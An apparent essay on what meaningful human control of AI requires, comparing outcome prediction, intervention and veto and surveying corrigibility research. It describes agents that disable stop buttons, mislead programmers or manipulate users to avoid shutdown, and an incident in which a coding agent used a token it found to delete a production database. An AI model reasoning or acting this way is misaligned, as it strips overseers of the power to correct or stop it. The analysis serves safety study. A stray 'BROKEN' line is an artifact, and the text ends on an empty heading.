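# Is predictability of outcomes the right test for meaningful human control of AI?

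## Three definitions of control and an example that separates them

Human control of artificial intelligence means, roughly, that people, and not the system alone, decide what the system does. Laws and company policies often require such control without saying what it involves. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that rules on human oversight, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, risk writing vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into law. In the debate over autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" means human control substantial enough to satisfy law and ethics, but people who use the phrase disagree about what that requires. The same dispute now arises over AI agents, which pursue a task through a series of their own actions, such as running commands or using websites.

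This section compares three definitions of control. Outcome predictability means the overseer (the person or body meant to control the system) can say in advance, to a stated accuracy, what results the system will produce. The ability to intervene means the overseer can stop, redirect or correct the system while it acts, in time to change the result. The ability to veto means the overseer can refuse a proposed action before the system carries it out.

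### What each definition requires

Nearly all the work that outcome predictability requires comes before the system starts. Someone has to collect a record of earlier runs or build a model of the system, and then state how accurate the forecast is. The system has to behave consistently enough for the record to be informative, and its surroundings have to stay much the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), points out that predictability depends on the environment as well as the technical design, so a robot that functions predictably in one environment may stop doing so in another. The overseer needs no time once the system is running, because a forecast gives them nothing further to do.

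Intervention requires much more during the run. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, define controllability in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) as the property that "allows a controller to intervene". They require the system to be able to show the controller its state and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. According to the ICRC, the human needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link or a physical switch. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) observe that a pause button is no help to a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Stopping may also be the wrong move, since, as the ICRC notes, an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

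A veto gives the overseer time to decide but slows the task, because the system has to halt before each action, describe it in a form that a person can judge, and wait. The overseer has to be present for every proposal, have the authority to refuse it, and know enough to tell a bad proposal from a good one. If any of these conditions is missing, the veto is a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made, which lends "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. A veto also gives the overseer no power over an action that has already been approved.

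Published definitions of control are mostly about the ability to intervene and refuse. Bengio and colleagues, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), describe control in the International AI Safety Report as the ability to oversee a system and "adjust or halt its behavior". Manheim and Homewood use a definition from management research, the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", which includes setting limits beforehand as well as vetoing or stopping an action. Neither definition mentions forecasting, though the ICRC holds that a supervisor generally needs to know how a system will function in order to judge when to intervene. ISO/IEC likewise describe controlling as comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting any mismatch, although "expected" could mean what the designers want rather than what they foresee.

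### What "predictable" can mean

The ICRC uses predictability in a narrow sense to mean knowledge of how a system works, and in a broad sense to mean knowledge of the outcomes of using it. Its example of the difference is an anti-personnel mine, which goes off when anything over a certain weight presses on it. The person who lays the mine knows this but cannot say who will step on it, or when.

A person can also predict an agent's result correctly and be wrong about how the agent will reach it. One agent that Passi and Singh describe had to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. Its numbers fell within the permitted error. Only a review of its steps showed that it had used a single fly to represent the group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed.

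For agents, this distinction has a finer version, between predicting the next action and predicting the final result. An agent might delete the same files every night in a different order, which makes the result predictable even though the next command is not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent repeatedly on one task and measures both whether it succeeds or fails each time and whether it takes similar steps. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "predictability" far more broadly, to cover everything from a single user's query to the direction of the whole field.

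Forecasts also differ in form. "The agent will delete only unused files" is a single forecast that will be true or false by morning. Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the jobs given an 80% chance of success do succeed. Calibration alone can be nearly useless. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its jobs and the forecaster says "80%" every night, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use them to identify which nights will go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also score discrimination, which is whether the successes received higher confidence than the failures.

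With a bounded prediction, the overseer knows which outcomes are impossible but not which of the others will occur. If the agent has permission to delete files in only one folder, and the permission system works, the rest of the storage is safe whatever the agent does in that folder. Rabanser and colleagues class limits on the severity of failures as "safety" and use "predictability" for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its performance. Someone can therefore consider an agent unpredictable and still be sure that it can't do serious harm.

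Reliability is separate from predictability because it concerns how often a system fails. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs on which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, which is useless but entirely predictable. When two agents fail equally often, predictability still makes a practical difference. If one fails on every file with an accent in its name and the other fails on the same number of files at random, a company can keep accented files away from the first but has no such remedy for the second.

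Prediction also doesn't require understanding why a system acts. Someone who has no idea what goes on inside an agent can still make a good forecast from a long enough record of similar jobs. The landmine is the opposite case, because anyone can understand how it works and still be unable to foresee the consequences.

### Deleting 400 files overnight

Suppose a company has an agent clear unused files from its storage overnight. The job takes 400 deletions, and the danger is that some of the files are still in use. The company could set this up in four ways.

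| Arrangement | Outcome predictability | Ability to intervene | Ability to veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Good forecasts from 1,000 earlier jobs, no way to stop | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| B. A stop button that takes five minutes to act; the deletions take two | Fails | Fails, though the button works | Fails |
| C. A person approves each deletion | Fails, but gives a bound | Passes for the job as a whole | Passes |
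| D. No forecast, but the company can undo any deletion for 30 days | Fails, but gives a bound | Disputed | Disputed |

Suppose that in arrangement A, 990 of the 1,000 earlier jobs removed only unused files, and the other ten each also removed at most five files that were in use. The company can then estimate the chance that tonight's job will remove only unused files at about 99%, but it can't rule out a disaster. A thousand jobs without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.3% per job (0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.05). At that rate, a nightly job would cause roughly one disaster a year. These estimates also assume that tonight resembles the earlier nights, and if it doesn't, the staff can watch the job but can't intervene.

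The stop button in B takes effect too late. The agent deletes more than three files a second, and even if someone presses the button at the first deletion, the signal takes effect three minutes after the last file is gone. An auditor might still pass the arrangement, because the agent displays its state and accepts the instruction, as ISO/IEC require. But the agent can't execute that instruction during the two minutes it spends deleting files, which is close to what ISO/IEC call an out-of-control state. If the job took twenty minutes, pressing the same button at the first deletion would save 300 of the 400 files. Whether an overseer can intervene therefore depends on both how fast the agent acts and how fast the stop signal takes effect.

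Under C, someone has to stay up to approve each deletion. At twenty seconds a file, this takes about two and a quarter hours. The overseer can't say in advance which files the agent will propose, but the veto gives them a bounded prediction that no file will be deleted without their approval. They can also intervene in the job as a whole by refusing the other 350 requests if the first fifty look odd. At three seconds a file, the review takes twenty minutes. The overseer still formally has a veto, but it is unclear whether they read the file names.

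Arrangement D is the hardest to classify. It fails all three definitions as written, because nobody forecasts anything, can stop the agent, or approves a deletion. Yet a company that cares only about still having its files next month might choose it. Manheim and Homewood would call the undo a remedy, and so a form of oversight rather than control, because they use "control" for what happens before or during the act. But they also concede that the label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Their example is a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which can be described as a machine plus an outside check or as a single system that includes a person. The 30-day undo period can also be described in two ways. If the deletion is complete when the agent finishes, restoring a file on day ten is a repair. If the deletion is complete only when the company loses the file for good,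 restoring it on day ten interrupts an action still under way, and the overseer can veto the final loss until day 30.

The verdicts conflict most sharply between A and D. Someone who equates control with prediction ranks the forecast first and thinks the undo gives little control, while someone who cares about being able to change the result ranks the forecast last.

### Undo as a safeguard

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and wiped the live data of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. In Railway's account, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent a single deletion command through Railway's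 programming interface. The command took effect at once, with no undo option, although the same action on Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period. Railway extended the grace period to the programming interface in an update of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The OECD's entry lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage, while Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all the data.

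The usefulness of an undo therefore depends on certain conditions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three for restoring things exactly: a full record of the earlier state, the power to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The company's 30-day window can meet the first two, but it fails the third if a customer tried to open a deleted file before it was restored. Restoring can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi put back a saved copy of a whole file that someone had since edited, those edits were lost.

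Many actions cannot be undone. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people check an agent's work afterward and reverse what they dislike, arguing that judging a result is often easier than judging a proposal. Because an email can't be unsent after a short while, *GoEX* limits the possible damage instead, for instance by letting the agent read messages but not send them. The agent design in *Parallax* (2026) takes a snapshot before any destructive action and requires human approval for irreversible external actions, so that people can veto what they could not undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that one can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but that this does not restore the files the agent has already changed.

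Exact reversal also seems to be rare. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, and in their draft only 31 changed something that the user could restore exactly. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and put two tools in that class. Those are judgments by people close to the project, and the drop from 31 to two suggests that the count depends heavily on what one considers an effect. Of 435 works on agents with long-term memory, *Always-On Agents* (2026) counts 27 that offer any form of rollback.

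### Why speed forces a choice

When a clerk deletes files by hand over a week, a manager can forecast the result, interrupt, and sign off on doubtful cases, so it hardly matters which of these we call control. The choice matters more when an agent takes hundreds of fast steps. A stop button has to work within seconds, and a veto requires one person to make hundreds of decisions. Forecasting also gets harder because small errors add up. If each deletion is correct with probability 99.9%, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are correct is only about 67%. A company that wants control then has to decide which of the three to work on, and evidence from several fields bears on that decision. Philosophers have argued over whether control requires prediction at all. Formal models of corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction or shutdown and does not work against it,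 bear on whether a stop button keeps working once the agent can affect it. Weapons rules and copyright rulings show what lawyers and officials settled on when they had to decide what counts as control. Experiments and accident reports show what people do with a button or a veto once they rely on a machine, and measurements of current agents show how well anyone can forecast them and how often their users step in.

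## Philosophical arguments: whether control requires prediction

### An eclipse and a manager

Predicting an outcome accurately is not enough to control it. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to within seconds, years ahead, but nobody can influence whether or when it happens.

Defenders of prediction can reply that people choose whether to start an AI agent, unlike an eclipse, and that a good forecast tells them what they are choosing. Most of us would say that a good archer controls where an arrow lands, even though the archer can't call it back. The eclipse example therefore doesn't rule out a more modest view, on which control is a forecast plus the decision to launch. But this kind of control ends at launch. If the company that can forecast its overnight deletions but not stop them learns at 2 a.m. that tonight's folder contains the payroll, its staff can do nothing to save it.

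A newspaper editor manages reporters without knowing in the morning what they will bring back by evening, since their job is to find out things the editor doesn't know. But the editor assigns the work, sends drafts back, and refuses to print some of them. Most people would say that the editor controls what the paper prints. If they are right, control doesn't require a detailed forecast of the results.

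Control may still require limited prediction. A newspaper editor, for example, expects that reporters won't invent their sources and that nothing will go to print without the editor's review. Without some such expectations, the editor couldn't tell whether a late reporter was pursuing a great story or neglecting the job, and wouldn't know when to step in.

This reply is right, but easy to overstate. An editor can recognise a libellous article on reading it, without having predicted anything about it. But the editor does need to know in advance that the harm won't be complete before they read it. Similarly, an overseer who checks on an agent every ten minutes needs to know that the agent can't do anything disastrous and permanent between checks. That is a limited prediction, and much easier to make than a forecast of the agent's work.

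The manager example has another weakness. An editor's control works partly because reporters answer for what they write. A reporter who fears a lawsuit checks the facts without being told. Nobody can sue or shame an AI agent, so if its work goes wrong, the responsibility has to fall on some person or on nobody.

### Responsibility for a machine that learns

The best-known case for prediction is made by Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*, which argues that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict. On his account, responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual makes clear who had control, because it lists what the device will do and so lets the operator handle it predictably. If someone uses a candle properly and burns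 the house down, the operator is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects a candle to explode.

This arrangement doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. It changes its own rules, so no manual can list what it will do. Matthias gives the example of an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run. But the elevator learns by trial and error, so errors are part of the design, and the manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this one. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or find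 a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

Matthias's examples don't separate prediction from the ability to intervene, though. In one, a technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole. Matthias excuses the technician because a sandstorm hid the ground and radio signals took 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle doesn't learn, and the technician is excused because he couldn't see or steer in time to intervene. Matthias also says that the elevator's maker could not have "predicted or averted" the delay, which makes the inability to avert it as important as the inability to predict it. Suppose the tower had a caretaker who could answer the executive's call and send up a car by hand. The elevator would be just as unpredictable, but a caretaker who ignored the call for half an hour would clearly be to blame. So the responsibility gap opens when people can neither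 foresee a harm nor do anything about it.

Matthias anticipates the objection that a manufacturer can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically. In a footnote he imagines knowing that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, and he dismisses this as useless for the question of responsibility because it doesn't guarantee against errors. That is a very strict standard. Surgeons can't guarantee that a given patient will survive, but they still answer for recommending an operation with a 3% death rate when a safer one would have worked. People regularly hold each other responsible for taking a risk, even when they don't think anyone knew the outcome. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without advertising the dangers. He calls that "a different point", but a court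 or an angry executive would probably care about it most.

A coin toss illustrates the same objection more simply. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that if you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you have to accept that others will hold you accountable for the result. They also describe a drunk driver who may be unable to control the car at the time of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. In both cases, the person is responsible because of what they chose to rely on, even if they didn't predict the result.

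A person who tosses a coin knows both possible outcomes. The elevator's maker is in a similar position, because long waits are an obvious thing for an elevator to produce. Matthias's robot dog is a harder case. He imagines an advanced version of Sony's toy AIBO that discovers it can save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. If the parents had every reason to think they had bought something that walks, they are more like someone who tosses a coin and sees it explode. So the replies to Matthias shrink the responsibility gap without closing it. The remaining gap consists of harms outside the range that anyone could reasonably have foreseen. To avoid those, people need to predict the limits of what a system might do, and a forecast of each step wouldn't add anything.

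An argument about responsibility may also establish little about control. A person who settles a matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome, but they control only the decision to use a coin and not how it lands.

### Guidance control and the unused veto

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will, distinguish two kinds of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Regulative control is the power both to do something and to do otherwise. Guidance control concerns only how the act actually came about. For example, a learner turns right in a driving school's car with two sets of controls. The instructor lets it happen, but would have forced the car to the right if the learner had tried to go left. The learner guided the car to the right but could not have made it go anywhere else.

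The example derives from one that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can force him to do it, but will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise, because Black played no part in what happened.

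According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the act must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances a strong reason against the act would have prevented it. Someone with severe agoraphobia who stays indoors while a neighbour needs help in the street fails this condition, because even a reason they fully accept doesn't get them to go outside. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out processes such as brainwashing.

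Philosophers mostly discuss Jones, but Black is more interesting for oversight because an overseer who holds a veto and never uses it is in a similar position. Black can guarantee that the act happens, while the overseer can only guarantee that it doesn't. But both have power over the result, and neither leaves any trace of having used it. If control is simply an ability, the overseer has it even without using the veto.

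Suppose two people each review 400 proposed deletions and approve all of them. One reads every file name and would have refused to delete the payroll, while the other clicks "approve" without reading. Both had the same power to refuse and left the same record, but they differ on Fischer and Ravizza's first condition, because only the careful reviewer would have decided differently if a proposal had been bad. The careful reviewer therefore had guidance control over each approval without refusing once. A company could test which kind of reviewer it employs by including a few files that obviously should be kept.

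Frankfurt's story also depends on prediction. Black has to be an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, because otherwise he would step in too late or for no reason. Critics have used this against Frankfurt. If the sign Black relies on guarantees what Jones will do, then something determined the decision beforehand, and people who think responsibility is incompatible with determinism will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have surprised Black, and so could have done otherwise. Whichever side is right, an overseer who intervenes silently has to predict what the agent is about to do. With a veto, the agent has to announce its next action, so the overseer needn't predict the action but still has to work out what it will lead to.

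### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their definition of meaningful human control over machines on guidance control. They treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for guidance control accordingly.

Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. If there were children at a target, a weapon that meets the condition would detect them and act differently, because its commanders have reason not to kill children. A well-known image classifier would have seemed predictable from its record, since it sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without mistakes.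 But it fails the condition because it relied on snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects its use might have. The same person must also understand that others may justly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly where a weapon is unreliable but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they know all the relevant facts, but the weapon is not under meaningful human control because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

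Neither condition includes a forecast of what the system will do or a stop button, and the omission is deliberate. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a person must make a decision shortly before each attack. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure before deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. Control in their sense does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, and is plainly culpable for that reason.

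Tracking requires that the agent that deletes files would spare a file if someone still needed it. An agent that goes by the date a file was last opened would fail this condition, because it would delete a tax record that nobody has opened in six years but that the law requires the company to keep. Tracing requires at least one employee who both knows that the agent goes by the date and accepts that a lost tax record would be their fault. A company could fail to meet either condition even if the agent had run successfully for a thousand nights.

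The account still relies partly on prediction, although it doesn't require an unconditional forecast of what will happen tonight. Tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that haven't arisen, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people to be able to verify this. Anyone who verifies that the agent would spare a tax record has made a conditional prediction about what it will do if one turns up. Tracing requires someone to understand the possible effects of using the system, which comes close to a bounded prediction.

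Leaving out the stop button seems to me the more serious omission to defend, since both conditions describe a system that works.

 BROKEN

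## Formal models of agents that accept correction

A stop button gives people control only while it works, and a capable agent may be able to affect whether it works. A simple script that deletes files can't do this deliberately, because nothing in it represents the button. A more capable agent might model its surroundings, including the button, the people who can press it, and what would happen to its task if they did. Researchers have used decision theory to work out how such an agent would behave. In their models, an agent "prefers" a result only in the sense that it would choose it.

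### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose the agent that clears the company's storage earns one point for each unused file it deletes and maximises its expected score. It would delete all 400 files if left alone, but it estimates a 25% chance that someone will stop it halfway, which lowers its expected score to 350. If disabling the stop button takes as much time as five deletions, the agent can secure 395 points by disabling it first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The agent has a reason to disable the button even if it has no fear of death, because being stopped would prevent it from deleting the remaining files.

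Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now, even if it understands that its designers meant something else. By that standard a correction looks like a loss, so the agent has reason to prevent it, and perhaps to hide that it needs correcting.

Researchers disagree about how much this proves about real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Staying switched on might serve one goal and damage another, so the argument needs assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to the work of Alexander Turner and colleagues, who argued that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown under most value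 functions, or ways of assigning value to outcomes. The paper objects that what happens under most value functions is little evidence about the one a particular agent has.

These are good objections to the claim that mathematics alone shows that AI systems will resist shutdown. How current models respond to stop commands is an empirical question. But a company that relies on a stop button needs a positive reason to think the agent won't interfere with the button, and the objections don't provide one.

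### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues say a corrigible agent must meet at least four requirements. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. Soares and colleagues wouldn't call a hostile agent corrigible just because it was confined, because they think it unwise to build an agent that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

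They then study a much smaller problem. An agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The obvious design gives the agent its ordinary task score if the programmers don't press the button and a separate score for shutting down if they do.

That second score is hard to choose. Say the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent expects 6. If misleading the programmers would lower the task score to 9 but cut the chance of a press to 10%, the agent would expect 8.3 from doing so, and it misleads them. If shutting down is worth 20, the incentive reverses. The agent expects 15 if it behaves normally and 18.9 if it gives up 1 point on the task to raise the chance of a press to 90%, for example by doing something alarming. The two scores must be about equal for the agent to gain nothing by influencing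 the programmers.

Utility indifference is a method for keeping the scores equal as circumstances change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduces it with a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would simply take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it were indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that someone shuts down receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

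*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, *U*ₙ is the task score, *U*ₛ is the shutdown score, and E is the expected value. The correction adds the score the agent would have expected from the task and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't sacrifice any of its task score to make a press more or less likely. Before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press it.

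An agent that behaves this way has no reason to prepare for its shutdown button to be pressed. If it writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, it won't spend even a second making sure the machines stop when the programmers shut it down, so the cranes could keep running afterwards.

The method can also lead the agent to press its own button. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected task score given an unpressed button is then 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 on tails as well. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". On a larger project, the same reasoning could lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever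 they fail.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, later designed a safety layer that gives an agent an incentive to protect the layer's main parts. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman leaves open how the agent should behave after a successful attack on it.

### The off-switch game and the fallible overseer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a different kind of agent, one that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. When it has an action in mind, it can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to approve or veto it.

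Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

| Agent's choice | Good action (90%) | Bad action (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait for an overseer who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 9 − 11*e* |

With a perfect overseer, the agent should wait, because the overseer will refuse only when refusal helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that an agent of this kind never gains by bypassing a rational human, and that it strictly gains by waiting if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

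But people make mistakes. If the overseer errs with probability *e* in either direction, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, which falls below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Past that point, the agent estimates that disabling the veto would serve the overseer better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

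Wrongly refusing good actions lowers the agent's expected value by up to 9 points, and wrongly approving bad ones lowers it by up to 2. An overseer who approves everything therefore leaves the agent with an expected value of 7, the same as it would get by acting at once, so the agent has no reason to bypass this person. An overseer who catches every bad action but also refuses a quarter of the good ones leaves it with only 6.75, so the agent bypasses the one person who would have prevented the loss of 20. If an agent never tries to evade a veto, the reason may be that the veto never blocks what the agent would do anyway.

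The 18% threshold also depends on what the agent believes. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, and it will wait only if the overseer errs less than about 2% of the time. But if the remaining 1% is the chance of a disaster worth −1,000, acting at once is worth slightly less than zero, and waiting is the best choice unless the overseer errs almost half the time. So the agent has the strongest reason to keep the overseer's veto when it takes the possibility of disaster seriously, and it may lose that reason as it becomes more confident.

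A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more when less is at stake, and set the probability of approving an action worth *U* at 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the overseer in the example refuses 12% of the good actions and approves 2% of the bad ones. Waiting for approval is then worth about 7.9, so the agent leaves the veto in place. With β = 10, the error rates rise to 27% and 12%, waiting is worth about 6.3, and the agent acts without approval. Experiments on human supervisors can show which error rates are realistic, but the agent in the model relies on its own estimate of the overseer's reliability, which may be wrong.

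The result also requires that the agent lose nothing by waiting. In the example, the veto adds at most 2 points, so an agent that would lose more than that by waiting would act at once, even with a perfect overseer. The human's decision must also be the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, gather information from them, and only then decide whether to act.

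The most important assumption is that the agent's goal is the human's good. Uncertainty makes an agent defer only on the questions that its designers left open. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It may well ask us about the colour, but it is not uncertain about making paperclips. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that maximises people's "internal satisfaction" would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

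*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance designers would have to strike when making an agent uncertain, since an agent that is too uncertain defers so much that it becomes useless. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the agent still needs some uncertainty if the human is boundedly rational, because otherwise it will disable the switch.

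### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control by what the agent and the human do, without assuming anything about how the agent works inside. In their model, the agent acts, and the human then either requests shutdown (*H* = 0) or doesn't. The agent then either shuts down (*S* = 0) or carries on. *U* measures how well things turn out for the human, with 0 as neutral. An agent that follows a policy π is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

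- **Obedience:** P^π(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down. The "do" means that this holds for any request, including one that the human would not normally make.
- **Vigilance:** if E^π[*U* | *I*] < E^π[*U*_{S=0} | *I*], then *H* = 0, where *I* is the information the human has and *U*_{S=0} is the value if the agent shuts down. In words, the human requests shutdown whenever carrying on is worse on average than stopping, given what they know. The agent has to ensure this with probability 1.
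- **Caution:** E^π[*U*_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off than neutral.

Caution is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable. If an agent runs the electricity grid and everything fails without it, an overseer may be right never to switch it off, so its perfect obedience is of little use.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the human does not lose on average (E^π[*U*] ≥ 0). Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The expected result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has an expected utility of at least zero under the caution condition.

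Carey and Everitt also define two weaker properties. A "weakly shutdown instructable" agent needs only P^π(*S* ≠ 0, *H* = 0) = 0, so it never ignores a shutdown request that the human actually makes. It might still have ignored a request that the human could have made on a whim but didn't. A "shutdown aligned" agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. If it is also cautious, the human again does not lose on average.

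But shutdown alignment can leave the human with no control. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It still shuts down when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. A user who wanted the chatbot to obey would get −1 from it, compared with 0 from shutting it down. Obedience and vigilance protect this user. Carey and Everitt prove that both conditions hold exactly when, even if people's wishes changed, people would still do at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down, as long as the change didn't make them less vigilant.

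None of this requires the overseer to forecast the outcome. Suppose a batch of deletions has a 95% chance of gaining 1 point and a 5% chance of losing 100. Its expected value is about −4, so a vigilant overseer stops it, even though their best forecast is that it would go well. An overseer who knows nothing about the agent can be vigilant by stopping every job, but then the agent does no work. Carey and Everitt note that more information about what the agent will do lets the human remain vigilant with fewer shutdowns. In their model, better prediction mainly helps the company avoid stopping good jobs.

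The definitions instead require good judgment about when to stop, which involves some prediction. The expected values in the vigilance condition depend on the agent's actual policy, so the overseer must judge correctly whether carrying on is worse on average than stopping. A crude rule is sometimes enough, such as stopping the agent whenever it opens a folder that isn't on its list. The company also needs a task that it can interrupt safely, as it usually can when clearing storage but may not be able to when moving a database. Anyone who certifies the agent as obedient is also making a limited prediction that it will stop on request, whatever else it does.

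Carey and Everitt use these definitions to compare earlier designs. Utility indifference makes an agent only weakly instructable, and only under several assumptions, including that the human remains vigilant when the agent is indifferent. A later variant, causal indifference, makes the agent plan for both receiving a shutdown request and not receiving one, as though its actions couldn't affect which happens. This gives the agent a reason to build machines that stop when it does, but no reason to keep the human properly informed.

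Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions. It works, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need to give instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. But their guarantee requires vigilance with probability one, and they expect existing methods to fall short of that in some cases.

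### Agents with no preference about when they stop

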